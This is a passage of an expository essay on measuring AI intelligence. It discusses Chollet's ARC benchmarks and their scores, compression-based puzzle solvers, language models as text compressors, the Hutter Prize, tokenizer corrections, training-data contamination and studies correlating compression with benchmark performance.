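| Bits known at the start | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Relevant bits offered in training | 80 | 160 | 20 |
| Bits missing given $R$ and the start | 60 | 60 | 10 |
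| $GD$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| $P + E$ | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| **$GD/(P+E)$** | **0.60** | **0.33** | **0.10** |

The slow learner retains only half of the information it receives each time, so training has to repeat it. The third system learned little because it already had most of the information. A task-based benchmark would give all three the same score.

The full measure averages this over the tasks $T$ that the evaluator has chosen:

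$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\Big[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\Big].$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the required skill level, $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching it, and the sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability.

The choice of tasks is therefore explicit, whereas in universal intelligence it is set indirectly by the reference machine. But Chollet's formula also depends on a reference machine, even after the division by $K(S)$, and nobody can compute its three quantities. An evaluator would need to find the shortest solution to the task and then work out how much of it was already present in a network's billions of parameters.

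### One ARC puzzle

ARC does not attempt the calculation. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle from the first version, the grids have four rows and four columns, with a few blank cells. With numbers standing for colours, one pair is:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| _ 1 2 3 | 4 1 2 3 |
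| 2 3 1 _ | 2 3 1 4 |
| _ 4 3 2 | 1 4 3 2 |
| 3 2 4 1 | 3 2 4 1 |

The rule is that every colour appears once in each row and each column.

An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved. Chollet's three quantities affect only how the puzzles are designed. Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that each puzzle has 2 to 6 example pairs, no two puzzles share a rule, and the rules use only "core knowledge" such as counting, movement, and same or different. The small number of examples limits experience, the reliance on core knowledge limits priors, and the new rules are meant to keep generalization difficult. If every solver had the same prior knowledge, dividing by $P+E$ would change little, and the share solved would be a fair substitute for the formula.

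Solvers start with different knowledge. A language model's training data includes a large part of the internet, with a good deal about grid puzzles, and its developer can train it further on similar ones. This prior knowledge would raise $P$ and lower $GD$ in the formula, but it can only help the model's ARC score.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* reports one kind of efficiency by plotting each score against the cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence means solving problems efficiently. That cost is useful to know, but it covers running the finished model and omits what went into training it. It also falls whenever computing gets cheaper.

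### From puzzles to games

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025. According to Case and Danger, its makers removed puzzles that a brute-force search could solve, usually combined two or more rules in each puzzle, and checked the difficulty on people, whose median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces still grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. ARC-AGI-3 is much closer than the earlier versions to Legg and Hutter's agent in an unknown environment, except that people designed its games to make sense to other people, which was not true of the boards that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used.

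The new format also restores part of the formula, the measure of experience. Each action in a game yields information, so the number of actions roughly measures experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses this number to compare models with people, and found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The comparison still doesn't account for what the model knew beforehand.

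### Scores at launch and now

*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) quotes Chollet's original judgement that no existing machine-learning technique appeared able to approach the test. Progress on the first version was slow. During the 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent (ARC Prize, 2024).

On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025. The competition for that version requires programs to run offline on limited hardware. Its best result at the end of 2025 was 24 percent, at a cost that ARC Prize estimated at $0.20 per task. A year later, the best result was 91.25 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize, which went to Yi-Chia Chen.

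ARC-AGI-3 needs two columns, because ARC Prize runs it in two ways. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses the provider's own software, which preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. The table gives each model's best score in percent:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
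|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, spring 2026 | below 1 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2 | – |

The spring figures come from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and the December ones from Faisal.

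The gap between the columns is mostly due to memory. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on simple games. In the official setup, no frontier model had got past the first level of one game. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once the software retained the model's reasoning and condensed long records.

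ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. In the standard setup, the score rose from 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at maximum. In the adapted setup, it was at least 98.4 percent at medium effort and above. More reasoning apparently made up for lost memory in the standard setup. The maximum run there also cost less than the medium run, $26,098 compared with $48,090, because a model takes fewer actions when it reasons more.

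The standard setup is the same for all providers, so it is better for comparing models with one another. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a machine with a person, since human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Chollet's formula applies to a whole system, including its memory. On that reading, the low standard scores underestimated what the models could learn.

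### Solving puzzles by compression

Some researchers have used compression to solve ARC puzzles rather than to score the solver. They rely on *minimum description length*, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that minimizes the combined length of the explanation and the details it leaves out. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* applied this principle to ARC grids in 2021.

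In the puzzle above, filling a blank cell with one of four colours takes 2 bits, so listing the answers for three grids with three blanks each takes 18 bits. The rule makes that list unnecessary and also fills in the blanks of a new grid, which the list cannot do. But the rule is the shorter description only if it takes fewer than 18 bits to state, and with so few examples, that depends largely on the choice of language. It is easy in a language with a command for "each colour once per row and column" and hopeless in one where the idea has to be built from loops and comparisons. A method that also encodes the starting grids can save more bits by using the rule, because the rule shortens the encoding of those grids too.

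CompressARC, which Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built on this principle, starts with a tiny neural network of 76,000 parameters and random weights. It learns from nothing except the puzzle in front of it:

1. The network generates all the grids of the puzzle, including the missing one, from a set of internal codes.
2. The training objective adds the approximate number of bits needed to specify the codes to the number needed to correct the grids that are known. A penalty on the network's weights keeps it from simply storing the grids there.
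3. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network by small adjustments, reduces the total.
4. The network's version of the missing grid becomes the answer. Nothing in training told it what that grid should be.

CompressARC solved 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it took about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card and used gradient descent instead of searching through possible programs. Solving 20 percent is remarkable for a network that has seen only one puzzle, and it is good evidence that short descriptions generalize to unseen cases. But the network's design favours some kinds of pattern from the start, so the result is not evidence of learning without prior knowledge.

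A solver can do better by compressing more puzzles together. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network, similar to a language model, from scratch on all the available puzzles at once, with the test answers hidden, so that what it learned from one puzzle could help with another. The network more than doubled CompressARC's score on ARC-AGI-1 but reached only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

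Case and Danger's AlexNot (2026) searches for programs that compress the example grids, without using a neural network, and judges each candidate by its errors and its complexity. An evolutionary algorithm changes and recombines the candidates, and hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns guide the search. AlexNot keeps many candidate programs with different weights, somewhat as the Solomonoff predictor does. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24 percent, but on a different set of puzzles, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

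Such a system can use compression to judge which of two programs is the better explanation, but it needs another way to generate the programs. Case and Danger's title lists search and pattern-matching alongside compression, and one of their headings reads "Compression Is Not All You Need". The best solvers get their candidate programs from large language models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a solver with 176 billion parameters whose agents write and test programs in separate workspaces while another agent revises their answers. It scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. These solvers also rely on compression, because pretraining a language model amounts to minimising the description of a vast body of text, whereas CompressARC minimises the description of one puzzle.

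AlexNot's result is also evidence against treating ARC scores as a measure of general ability. AlexNot scored 13 percent, more than four times o3's score, although o3 could write software, explain a legal judgment and solve competition mathematics. The two systems were tested on different sets of puzzles, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. AlexNot can do more than Sanghi and Dowe's IQ program, and a variant of it recovers differential equations from noisy measurements, but its general ability is still far below o3's.

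### What the fast saturation means

The first version of ARC was still unsolved after five years. On the second version, the winning competition score rose from 24 to 91 percent in one year. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the third version, in the adapted setup, less than six months after that version was released.

Part of the explanation is surely that the models improved. A model that masters an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than a person has learned something efficiently, whatever it knew beforehand. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra reducing the games to compact logical rules in a shorthand it had invented, which is close to how a good learner should behave under the theory. According to Faisal, the organisers also point out that AI systems proved major mathematical conjectures in the same year, and they think both achievements draw on the same abilities. The benchmark would have been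 a poor guide to this progress if scores had stayed near zero.

The other part lies in what the test left out. The makers deliberately chose puzzles that people find easy, so even a perfect score was never far above ordinary human performance. Case and Danger describe the original ARC as a test for the bare minimum of fluid intelligence and compare it to the handwritten digits once used to test machine vision. Competition adds pressure as well. Faisal counts 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams in 2026, and Frieder's agents had further training on records of their own attempts. As with SeqCoder's artificial sequences, hiding the questions does not stop developers from training systems for this kind of puzzle, and Chollet had set out to exclude skill gained that way.

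ARC's basis in a theory therefore gave it no special protection against saturation, because the scoring left out the part of the theory that would have protected it. Systems restricted to little training data still have much room to improve. Vakde considers the benchmark unsaturated for data efficiency, excluding language models and methods that rely on large amounts of synthetic data. The best such result Faisal mentions for ARC-AGI-2 is 35.69 percent, by a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch. ARC Prize has chosen a different direction for ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will require systems to invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

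## Measuring a language model as a compressor

All the tests described so far need someone to design tasks. To measure how well a language model compresses, an evaluator needs only a text and the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. The measurement takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but the result also depends on several choices unrelated to the model's ability.

### From probabilities to a compressed file

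A language model can supply the probabilities for arithmetic coding. The encoder and the decoder each run a copy of the model and add each token to its input after processing it, so both copies always predict the next token from the same context.

*High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) describes a practical version that cuts the text into rows and stores the first token of each row uncompressed. This lets a graphics processor work on many rows at once, but the model starts each row without context and predicts its opening badly, so the compressed file is larger.

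Both copies of the model must also produce identical probabilities. If one chip rounds a number differently from the other, the decoder may pick a wrong token, and everything after it will be wrong too. Evaluators can ignore this problem because they need only the file's length, which they get by adding up the surprise of every token.

To compare two such totals, evaluators have to use the same text, give each model the same amount of preceding text at each point, and decide whether to count the model's own size. They also need a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer.

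### Text models that compress images and speech

Most later work starts from an experiment by Delétang and colleagues. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches, recorded speech and random bytes, and compressed them with two kinds of language model. Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla had learned from large collections of mostly text. The others were small networks that Delétang and colleagues trained on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. All the models worked on pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

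| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random | Wikipedia, model size included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 | 89.5 |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 17.7 |
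| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although its training data was websites, books and code. The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech. The weights did not change during the test, so the model must have picked up the patterns from the earlier bytes of each piece, and its compression did improve as it processed more of a piece. The small network more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

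The comparison is fair to the standard compressors in one respect, because they could use the whole gigabyte to achieve the figures above. When gzip was limited to 2,048-byte pieces, as Chinchilla was, it compressed Wikipedia less, to 48.1 percent of its original size. The comparison is less fair to PNG, which normally compresses whole pictures and has less data to use in small grey patches. The Wikipedia column is the least informative about general ability because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

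The last column counts the model's weights as part of the compressed file, at two bytes per parameter. Chinchilla then needs 140 gigabytes to store one gigabyte of text.

### What the equivalence proof covers

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Noam Mazor, Andrew Morgan and Rafael Pass, October 2026) proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors that preserve alphabetical order. If one text comes before another alphabetically, its codeword does too. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out the slices in order. Converting a predictor into such a compressor adds at most 2 bits per text, and converting back adds none.

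The four-letter code from earlier, with `0` for a, `10` for b, `110` for c and `111` for d, preserves order and illustrates the second direction. If the decoder receives random bits, half of all strings start with 0 and decode to a, and a quarter start with 10 and decode to b, so the letters come out with exactly the probabilities that the code lengths imply. Whole texts have far too many possible bit strings to try them all, but because the code preserves order, the strings that decode to texts beginning with "The cat" form one unbroken range. A binary search finds both ends, and the width of the range gives the probability of that beginning. Dividing the probability of "The cat s" by that of "The cat" gives the probability that the next letter is s.

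The order in which data are read matters if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist, as most cryptographers believe. In that case, some data can be compressed to their entropy, but every efficient predictor has an excess loss on them that grows in proportion to their length. For example, a file might contain a long scrambled sequence followed by the short key that generated it. A compressor can read to the end, store only the key and let the decoder regenerate the sequence. A predictor reads from left to right and reaches the key last, so it encodes the whole sequence at full length.

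A text with a high loss may therefore still have a short description, even one that a practical program could find. One reason loss and program-writing tests might disagree is that a model that writes a program, as in the test by Yoran and colleagues, sees the whole sequence before it answers.

The proof also helps explain why ordinary compressors generate text so badly. The usual method measures how many bits each possible next symbol adds to the file. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, counting in whole bits rounds both to one half, which adds about 0.03 bits per symbol, or 29 bits over a thousand symbols. The new construction takes every probability from a single distribution over complete texts, so these errors do not build up.

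The theorem equates prediction with compression, but none of this shows that a good predictor can reason or write software. Whether better prediction or compression correlates with success on benchmarks is an empirical question.

### Three ways to count the model

Delétang and colleagues' two sets of figures follow different rules, and the choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested Qwen3 models on a megabyte of English news that appeared a year after the models' release. The table gives bits per byte, with uncompressed text at 8:

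| Compressor | Weights ignored | Weights included |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.80 | 4,801 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.66 | 32,001 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.60 | 112,001 |

The largest model compresses best if its weights aren't counted and worst by far if they are, because the weights make up nearly the whole total. With more text, the weights become a smaller share of that total. Greene estimates that the smallest model, with its weights counted, would overtake zstd, a standard compressor, at about 2.88 gigabytes of similar news.

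The weights count towards the compressed size because a program could otherwise contain the text and reproduce it from an empty file. With the weights included, memorised text takes up as many bits inside the model as it would outside. Counting them also means that, for any amount of text, some model size gives the smallest total. In Delétang and colleagues' experiments with small networks, larger networks reduced the total up to a point, after which the extra parameters added more bits than they saved.

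A third rule, *prequential coding*, avoids storing the weights by having the model learn while it compresses:

1. The encoder and the decoder start with the same untrained network, which they can generate from the same random seed.
2. The encoder uses the network's current predictions to encode the next stretch of text.
3. The decoder recovers that stretch with its identical network.
4. Both train their networks on it in exactly the same way, and the process repeats.

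The decoder rebuilds the weights as it decodes, so the total compressed length is just the length of the program plus the sum of the losses. Greene points out that this sum is the area under the training curve. A network that merely memorises does not reduce the total, because each stretch of data is encoded before the network trains on it.

Prequential coding comes closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence, because a slow learner's many early mistakes add to its total code length. But an evaluator cannot apply it to a finished model, because it requires the loss on every batch of training data when the model first saw it. Even with those losses, two developers' totals would not be comparable unless both had trained on the same data.

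### The Hutter Prize and tufazip

The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter founded in 2006, rewards contestants for compressing *enwik9*, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that restores it. Each one percent improvement on the record earns 5,000 euros. The programs may use at most 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor, and they must finish in about two days on one core of a 2021 laptop.

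The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* defends the rule as better than the more common method of testing on held-out data. A test text might also appear in the training data, perhaps because someone copied it to another website, and even a secret text might leak. Limiting the size of the program makes such leaks harmless.

The rule rewards small gains within a tiny program. The changes that won the 2024 prize for *fx2-cmix* included transformations specific to Wikipedia and a new order for the articles. A winner from July 2026, *cmix-obias*, contains only 23,002 bytes of pretrained weights, and much of the work went into making the program faster so that it could do more within the time limit. The rules explicitly allow programs that work on no other file. The organisers expect most progress to come from programs that learn the rules of language by themselves, but Fraser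 (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries are heavily fitted to enwik9 and asks whether a better one is more intelligent. The doubt is reasonable, because counting the program's size stops contestants from hiding the text in it but doesn't stop them from spending years adapting its design to one known file. A better order for the Wikipedia articles, for example, doesn't help the program compress any other text.

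The record for compressing enwik9 has been 100.4 megabytes since July 2026. A model whose weights take up more than that could not beat the record even if it predicted every byte perfectly. At two bytes per parameter, the limit is about 50 million parameters, and Chinchilla has 1,400 times as many. Tsai (2026) used an existing language model to reduce enwik9 to about 18 percent of its size, including the weights, which is better than LZMA2 but far from the record of 10 percent.

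A large network can still compete if it learns while compressing. *Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney) ranks programs on the same file and also counts the decompressor, but without the prize's hardware limits. In September 2026, tufazip took second place there. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a network with 163 million parameters, which would take 326 megabytes to store at two bytes each. The program instead contains a pretrained network of 34 million parameters, compressed to 4.33 megabytes, or about one bit per parameter. It copies this network's two trained layers into twelve, which then continue to learn separately during compression. The compressed file and decoder total 105.39 megabytes, or 0.84 bits per byte of the original file.

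tufazip's score measures how well a network learns from a single pass over a billion bytes after a very small head start. Frontier models learn from vastly more text, and their abilities depend on it. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that if a model is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte, it needs about 800 terabytes of test text to break even. It adds that in 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI.

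One compromise between the rules is the contest described in OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The weights and training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight processors, but the score was just the loss on held-out text. A size limit like this suits a contest in efficient design. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the best score fell from 1.2244 to 1.0565 bits per byte over six weeks, and counts 2,037 submissions.

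Evaluators of frontier models want to know what a model can do, which does not depend on its size on disk. It is therefore sensible to leave the weights out of the compressed size, but evaluators then need another way to guard against memorised text.

### Correcting for the tokenizer

Developers usually report loss per token, and models with different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a text is 1,000 bytes long:

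| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 330 |
| Loss per token, in nats | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 2.23 | 1.86 |
| Total, in nats | 200.0 | 204.6 |
| Total, in bits | 288.5 | 295.2 |
| **Bits per byte** | **0.289** | **0.295** |

Model B looks much better per token, yet it needs more bits for the whole text. Its tokens are shorter, so each one is easier to predict, but there are more of them. The correction multiplies the loss by the number of tokens, converts nats to bits and divides by the number of bytes:

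$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}\times\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2\times\text{bytes}}.$$

Differences between tokenizers also distort perplexity comparisons between real models. Taylor and McCoy measured models from several developers on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and converted every perplexity to the tokenizer of Llama 3. Mixtral's tokenizer produced 13.8 percent more tokens than Llama 3's, and the correction raised the perplexity of one Mixtral model by 21.6 percent. The correction can also change which model scores better. Before the correction, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters had a perplexity of 9.80, which is lower and therefore better than the 10.20 of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The correction raised Qwen's perplexity to 10.63, above Llama's.

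Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. A model may give some probability to "compression" as one token and some to the same word as two tokens, but the usual calculation counts only the version that the tokenizer produces. The model's true probability for the text is therefore slightly higher than its score implies.

The tokenizer also affects how well a model learns. When Delétang and colleagues trained a network with 38 million parameters on single characters, it compressed enwik9 to 6.4 percent of its original size, compared with 9.0 percent when it used a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. A network with 200,000 parameters did better with the larger vocabulary, reaching 19.3 percent compared with 22.9 percent on single characters. A score should reflect these differences because they are real differences in compression.

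### Which text to use

The choice of text can change a score more than the choice of model. The largest Qwen3 model in Greene's test compresses news to 0.60 bits per byte but James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which is full of invented words, to only 1.87. The language of the text also affects the score. Haddadi and Teahan (2026) note in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* that nearly all research on language models as compressors has used English. Bits per byte is also hard to compare across languages, because the standard encoding uses one byte for most English letters and two or three for characters in many other scripts.

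In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) therefore measured loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, from individual Reddit forums to programming languages. They also trained six models that differed only in their training data. Models trained only on a general web crawl did not improve steadily on some kinds of text as they trained on more data, which an average over all the text would have hidden.

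A model's score on even a narrow category of text can mislead. Magnusson and colleagues found a model with a perplexity of 14 (about 4 bits per token) on academic papers from one collection and 391,171 (about 19 bits per token) on papers from another, though the two collections overlap in content. The second figure doesn't show that the model is ignorant of science. Magnusson and colleagues warn that such gaps can come from how someone prepared the files, such as what formatting they left in, rather than from the writing.

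They also found that a few very common strings account for most of the loss, so an improvement in a particular skill may be hard to detect in the average. If the skill affects one token in a thousand, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 10 bits to 1, the average falls by only 0.009 bits per token.

### Test text in the training data

A model trained on the test text can partly reproduce it, so its loss will be too low. Magnusson and colleagues searched their training data for paragraphs that also occurred in the test text and removed every document that contained one. They ignored very short paragraphs, which may match by coincidence, and did not filter code, because it consists largely of short lines that recur often. The search finds only exact matches, so it would miss a lightly edited copy. An outside evaluator usually cannot search a developer's training data.

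Taylor and McCoy's results show how hard it is to interpret a score on an old public text. Llama 4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, had a higher perplexity than a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. Taylor and McCoy suggest that Scout's design is inefficient, but the smaller model may have memorised more of Wikipedia, and results on this one text cannot distinguish between these explanations.

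Text written after the model's release avoids most of the problem because the model can't have memorised it, which is why Greene chose recent news and a papal encyclical from May 2026. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes a contest on this principle, in which organisers would freeze the entries and score them on the next month's changes to Wikipedia.

The disadvantage is that the test has to change with every generation of models. If a 2027 model gets a lower loss on 2027 news than a 2026 model got on 2026 news, the later news may just have been easier to predict. To compare the models, the evaluator has to run both on the same new text, which is possible only while the older model is still available. Even then, the newer model was trained on more recent text, so a small improvement may come from that rather than from greater ability.

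### The part of the loss that nobody can remove

Part of any model's loss is the entropy of the text, which comes from things no reader could predict, such as a phone number or the choice between two equally good words. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) cites Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate of about 1 bit per character for English and reports that no program had reached it. The Qwen3 models now score well below 1 bit per character on news, so the estimate was too high, at least for this kind of text.

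This unknown floor under the loss does not affect a ranking, but it makes the size of an improvement hard to judge. Between the 4-billion and 14-billion Qwen3 models, the score on news falls from 0.656 to 0.599. If the floor is 0.55, the larger model has removed more than half of the smaller model's avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.30, it has removed only about a sixth. A curve that flattens may therefore mean that models have stopped improving, or that there is little left in the text to predict.

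### Why assistants need a different test

All of this applies to base models, which are trained to predict text. Post-training instead teaches a model to give helpful answers, follow instructions and complete tasks. Its probabilities then reflect what a good assistant would write next, which is often not what comes next in a newspaper article. For example, an assistant may put nearly all its probability on one way to begin an answer when people would use dozens. Its loss on ordinary text will usually rise as a result, so it would look less capable than the base model by this measure even if it had become far better at programming or mathematics.

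Models that reason before they answer are also difficult to measure, because the usual score uses the probabilities a model gives without reasoning. The model could reason before predicting each token, and a decoder could repeat that reasoning because it depends only on text already decoded. But at 1,000 tokens of reasoning per token of text, the 1,000-byte example, which is 250 tokens long, would require 250,000 tokens of reasoning.

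Outside evaluators may also lack the data they need. The calculation requires the model's probability for each actual next token, which a company that offers a model only through an online service may not reveal. The developer can easily calculate the loss of its own base model, and laboratories' published loss curves come from pretraining. But the system people eventually use has been through post-training and often has tools and time to reason, so its abilities can improve a great deal while the base model's score stays the same.

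## How well compression predicts performance on tasks

Researchers have mainly measured the same models on both text compression and tasks, to find out whether models that compress better also answer more exam questions correctly or write more working programs.

### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, is the broadest test. It covers 31 public base models released up to early 2024 (19 general-purpose, nine for code and three for mathematics). It compares each model's average score on 12 benchmarks, used as a stand-in for intelligence, with the bits the model needed to encode each character of recent text. Every model got the same 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context improves compression but doesn't help with short benchmark questions.

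They divided the benchmarks into three areas and chose a text to match each one:

| Area | Text | Benchmarks | Correlation | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Coding | GitHub code, mainly Python | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 |
| **All three** | Average of the above | 12 | −0.931 | 3.1 |

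A correlation of −1 would mean that all the models lay exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. At −0.93, bits per character account for about 87 percent of the variation in average scores. Most individual benchmarks also had correlations of around −0.9, and models with unusual architectures fitted the line as well as the others.

Compression predicts performance better when the text matches the ability being tested. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, the correlation weakened to −0.62, which accounts for 39 percent of the variation. They also had models solve school mathematics problems by writing short programs. Scores on this task had a correlation of about −0.73 with compression of code alone, −0.79 with compression of mathematics papers alone, and −0.93 with compression of a mixture of the two. An evaluator therefore has to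 decide which ability to measure before choosing the text, which makes the compression score less general than it first appears.

The line is also better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking models of similar ability. Its typical error is 3.1 points per model, so its typical error for the difference between two models is about 4.4 points. If the line predicts that one model will score 4.4 points higher than another, the order will be wrong about one time in six. The 31 models are also not fully independent evidence, because many are different sizes of the same model.

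Three of Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues left them out of the fit because a separate check suggested that they had seen benchmark questions during training. DeepSeek's code models also scored higher than predicted, possibly because their private training data resembled the tests, but there was no reliable way to check. Such a gap can be a useful warning that a developer has trained for the benchmark, but it can also mean that the developer has found a better way to teach the skill.

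### Newer code models

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and at first found no clear correlation. They suspected the three original benchmarks, which all tested Python code completion. Some newer models had seen instruction data during pretraining that raised their scores, while others lost points because they answered in the wrong format. StarCoder2-3B, for example, produced 136 empty answers on one test.

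They therefore changed several things:

- They replaced the three benchmarks with a collection that covers writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several languages.
- They gave every model a short extra round of training on 4,995 examples, just enough to teach it the answer format. StarCoder2-3B then produced only one empty answer.
- They measured compression on code from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, and again on private code.

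With these changes, 21 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters showed a correlation of −0.956 on both sets of code, but with the logarithm of the score rather than the score itself. On the curve that Xuyang and colleagues fitted, each saving of a fixed number of bits multiplies the score by the same factor, for example from 20 to 30 to 45, whereas on a straight line it would add the same number of points, from 20 to 30 to 40. They suggest that the earlier study covered only a short stretch of this curve, which looks almost straight.

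Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing how well the two versions fitted, but neither can hold everywhere, since both would eventually predict scores above 100 percent. The exact shape matters less than the fact that the correlation appeared only after they had tested the models under common conditions. Compression seems to track what base models can do under those conditions, which may differ a good deal from the scores their developers report. Because the benchmarks, the extra training and the test code all changed together, it is hard to know which change restored the correlation.

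Scores on single tasks again fitted the trend less closely than the average score did. Code repair scores were especially scattered, and scores on SQL, a language for querying databases, fitted less closely than those on Python. Xuyang and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is not yet good enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its compression.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

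Both of these studies compared finished models from different developers, which differ in many ways at once. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences by training more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They tested the models on 12 tasks, and tested the three largest runs repeatedly during training.

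Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the correlation between loss and score was −0.994. These results are the best evidence that loss can summarise the combined effect of model size and amount of training.

On eight tasks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token (a perplexity of about 9), after which their scores began to rise. Du and colleagues call such abilities *emergent*, meaning that only models with a lower loss have them.

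Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that abilities seem to appear this suddenly only because of how answers are scored. For example, a ten-token answer might count only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the chance of a completely correct answer jumps from 0.1 to 3 to 35 percent.

Du and colleagues tested this explanation on the four-option exam questions by replacing right-or-wrong scoring with two measures that change gradually. The first, the probability the model gave to the correct option, stayed at about 25 percent until the loss reached the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in all four probabilities. It improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for a model that gives every option a probability of 25 percent. The models were becoming less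 confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

That is good evidence that the scoring rule does not explain the jump on the exam questions. But Du and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis for the mathematics problems, where Schaeffer's explanation is most plausible because one slip in a chain of steps makes the final answer wrong. The scoring rule may still explain the jump on those problems.

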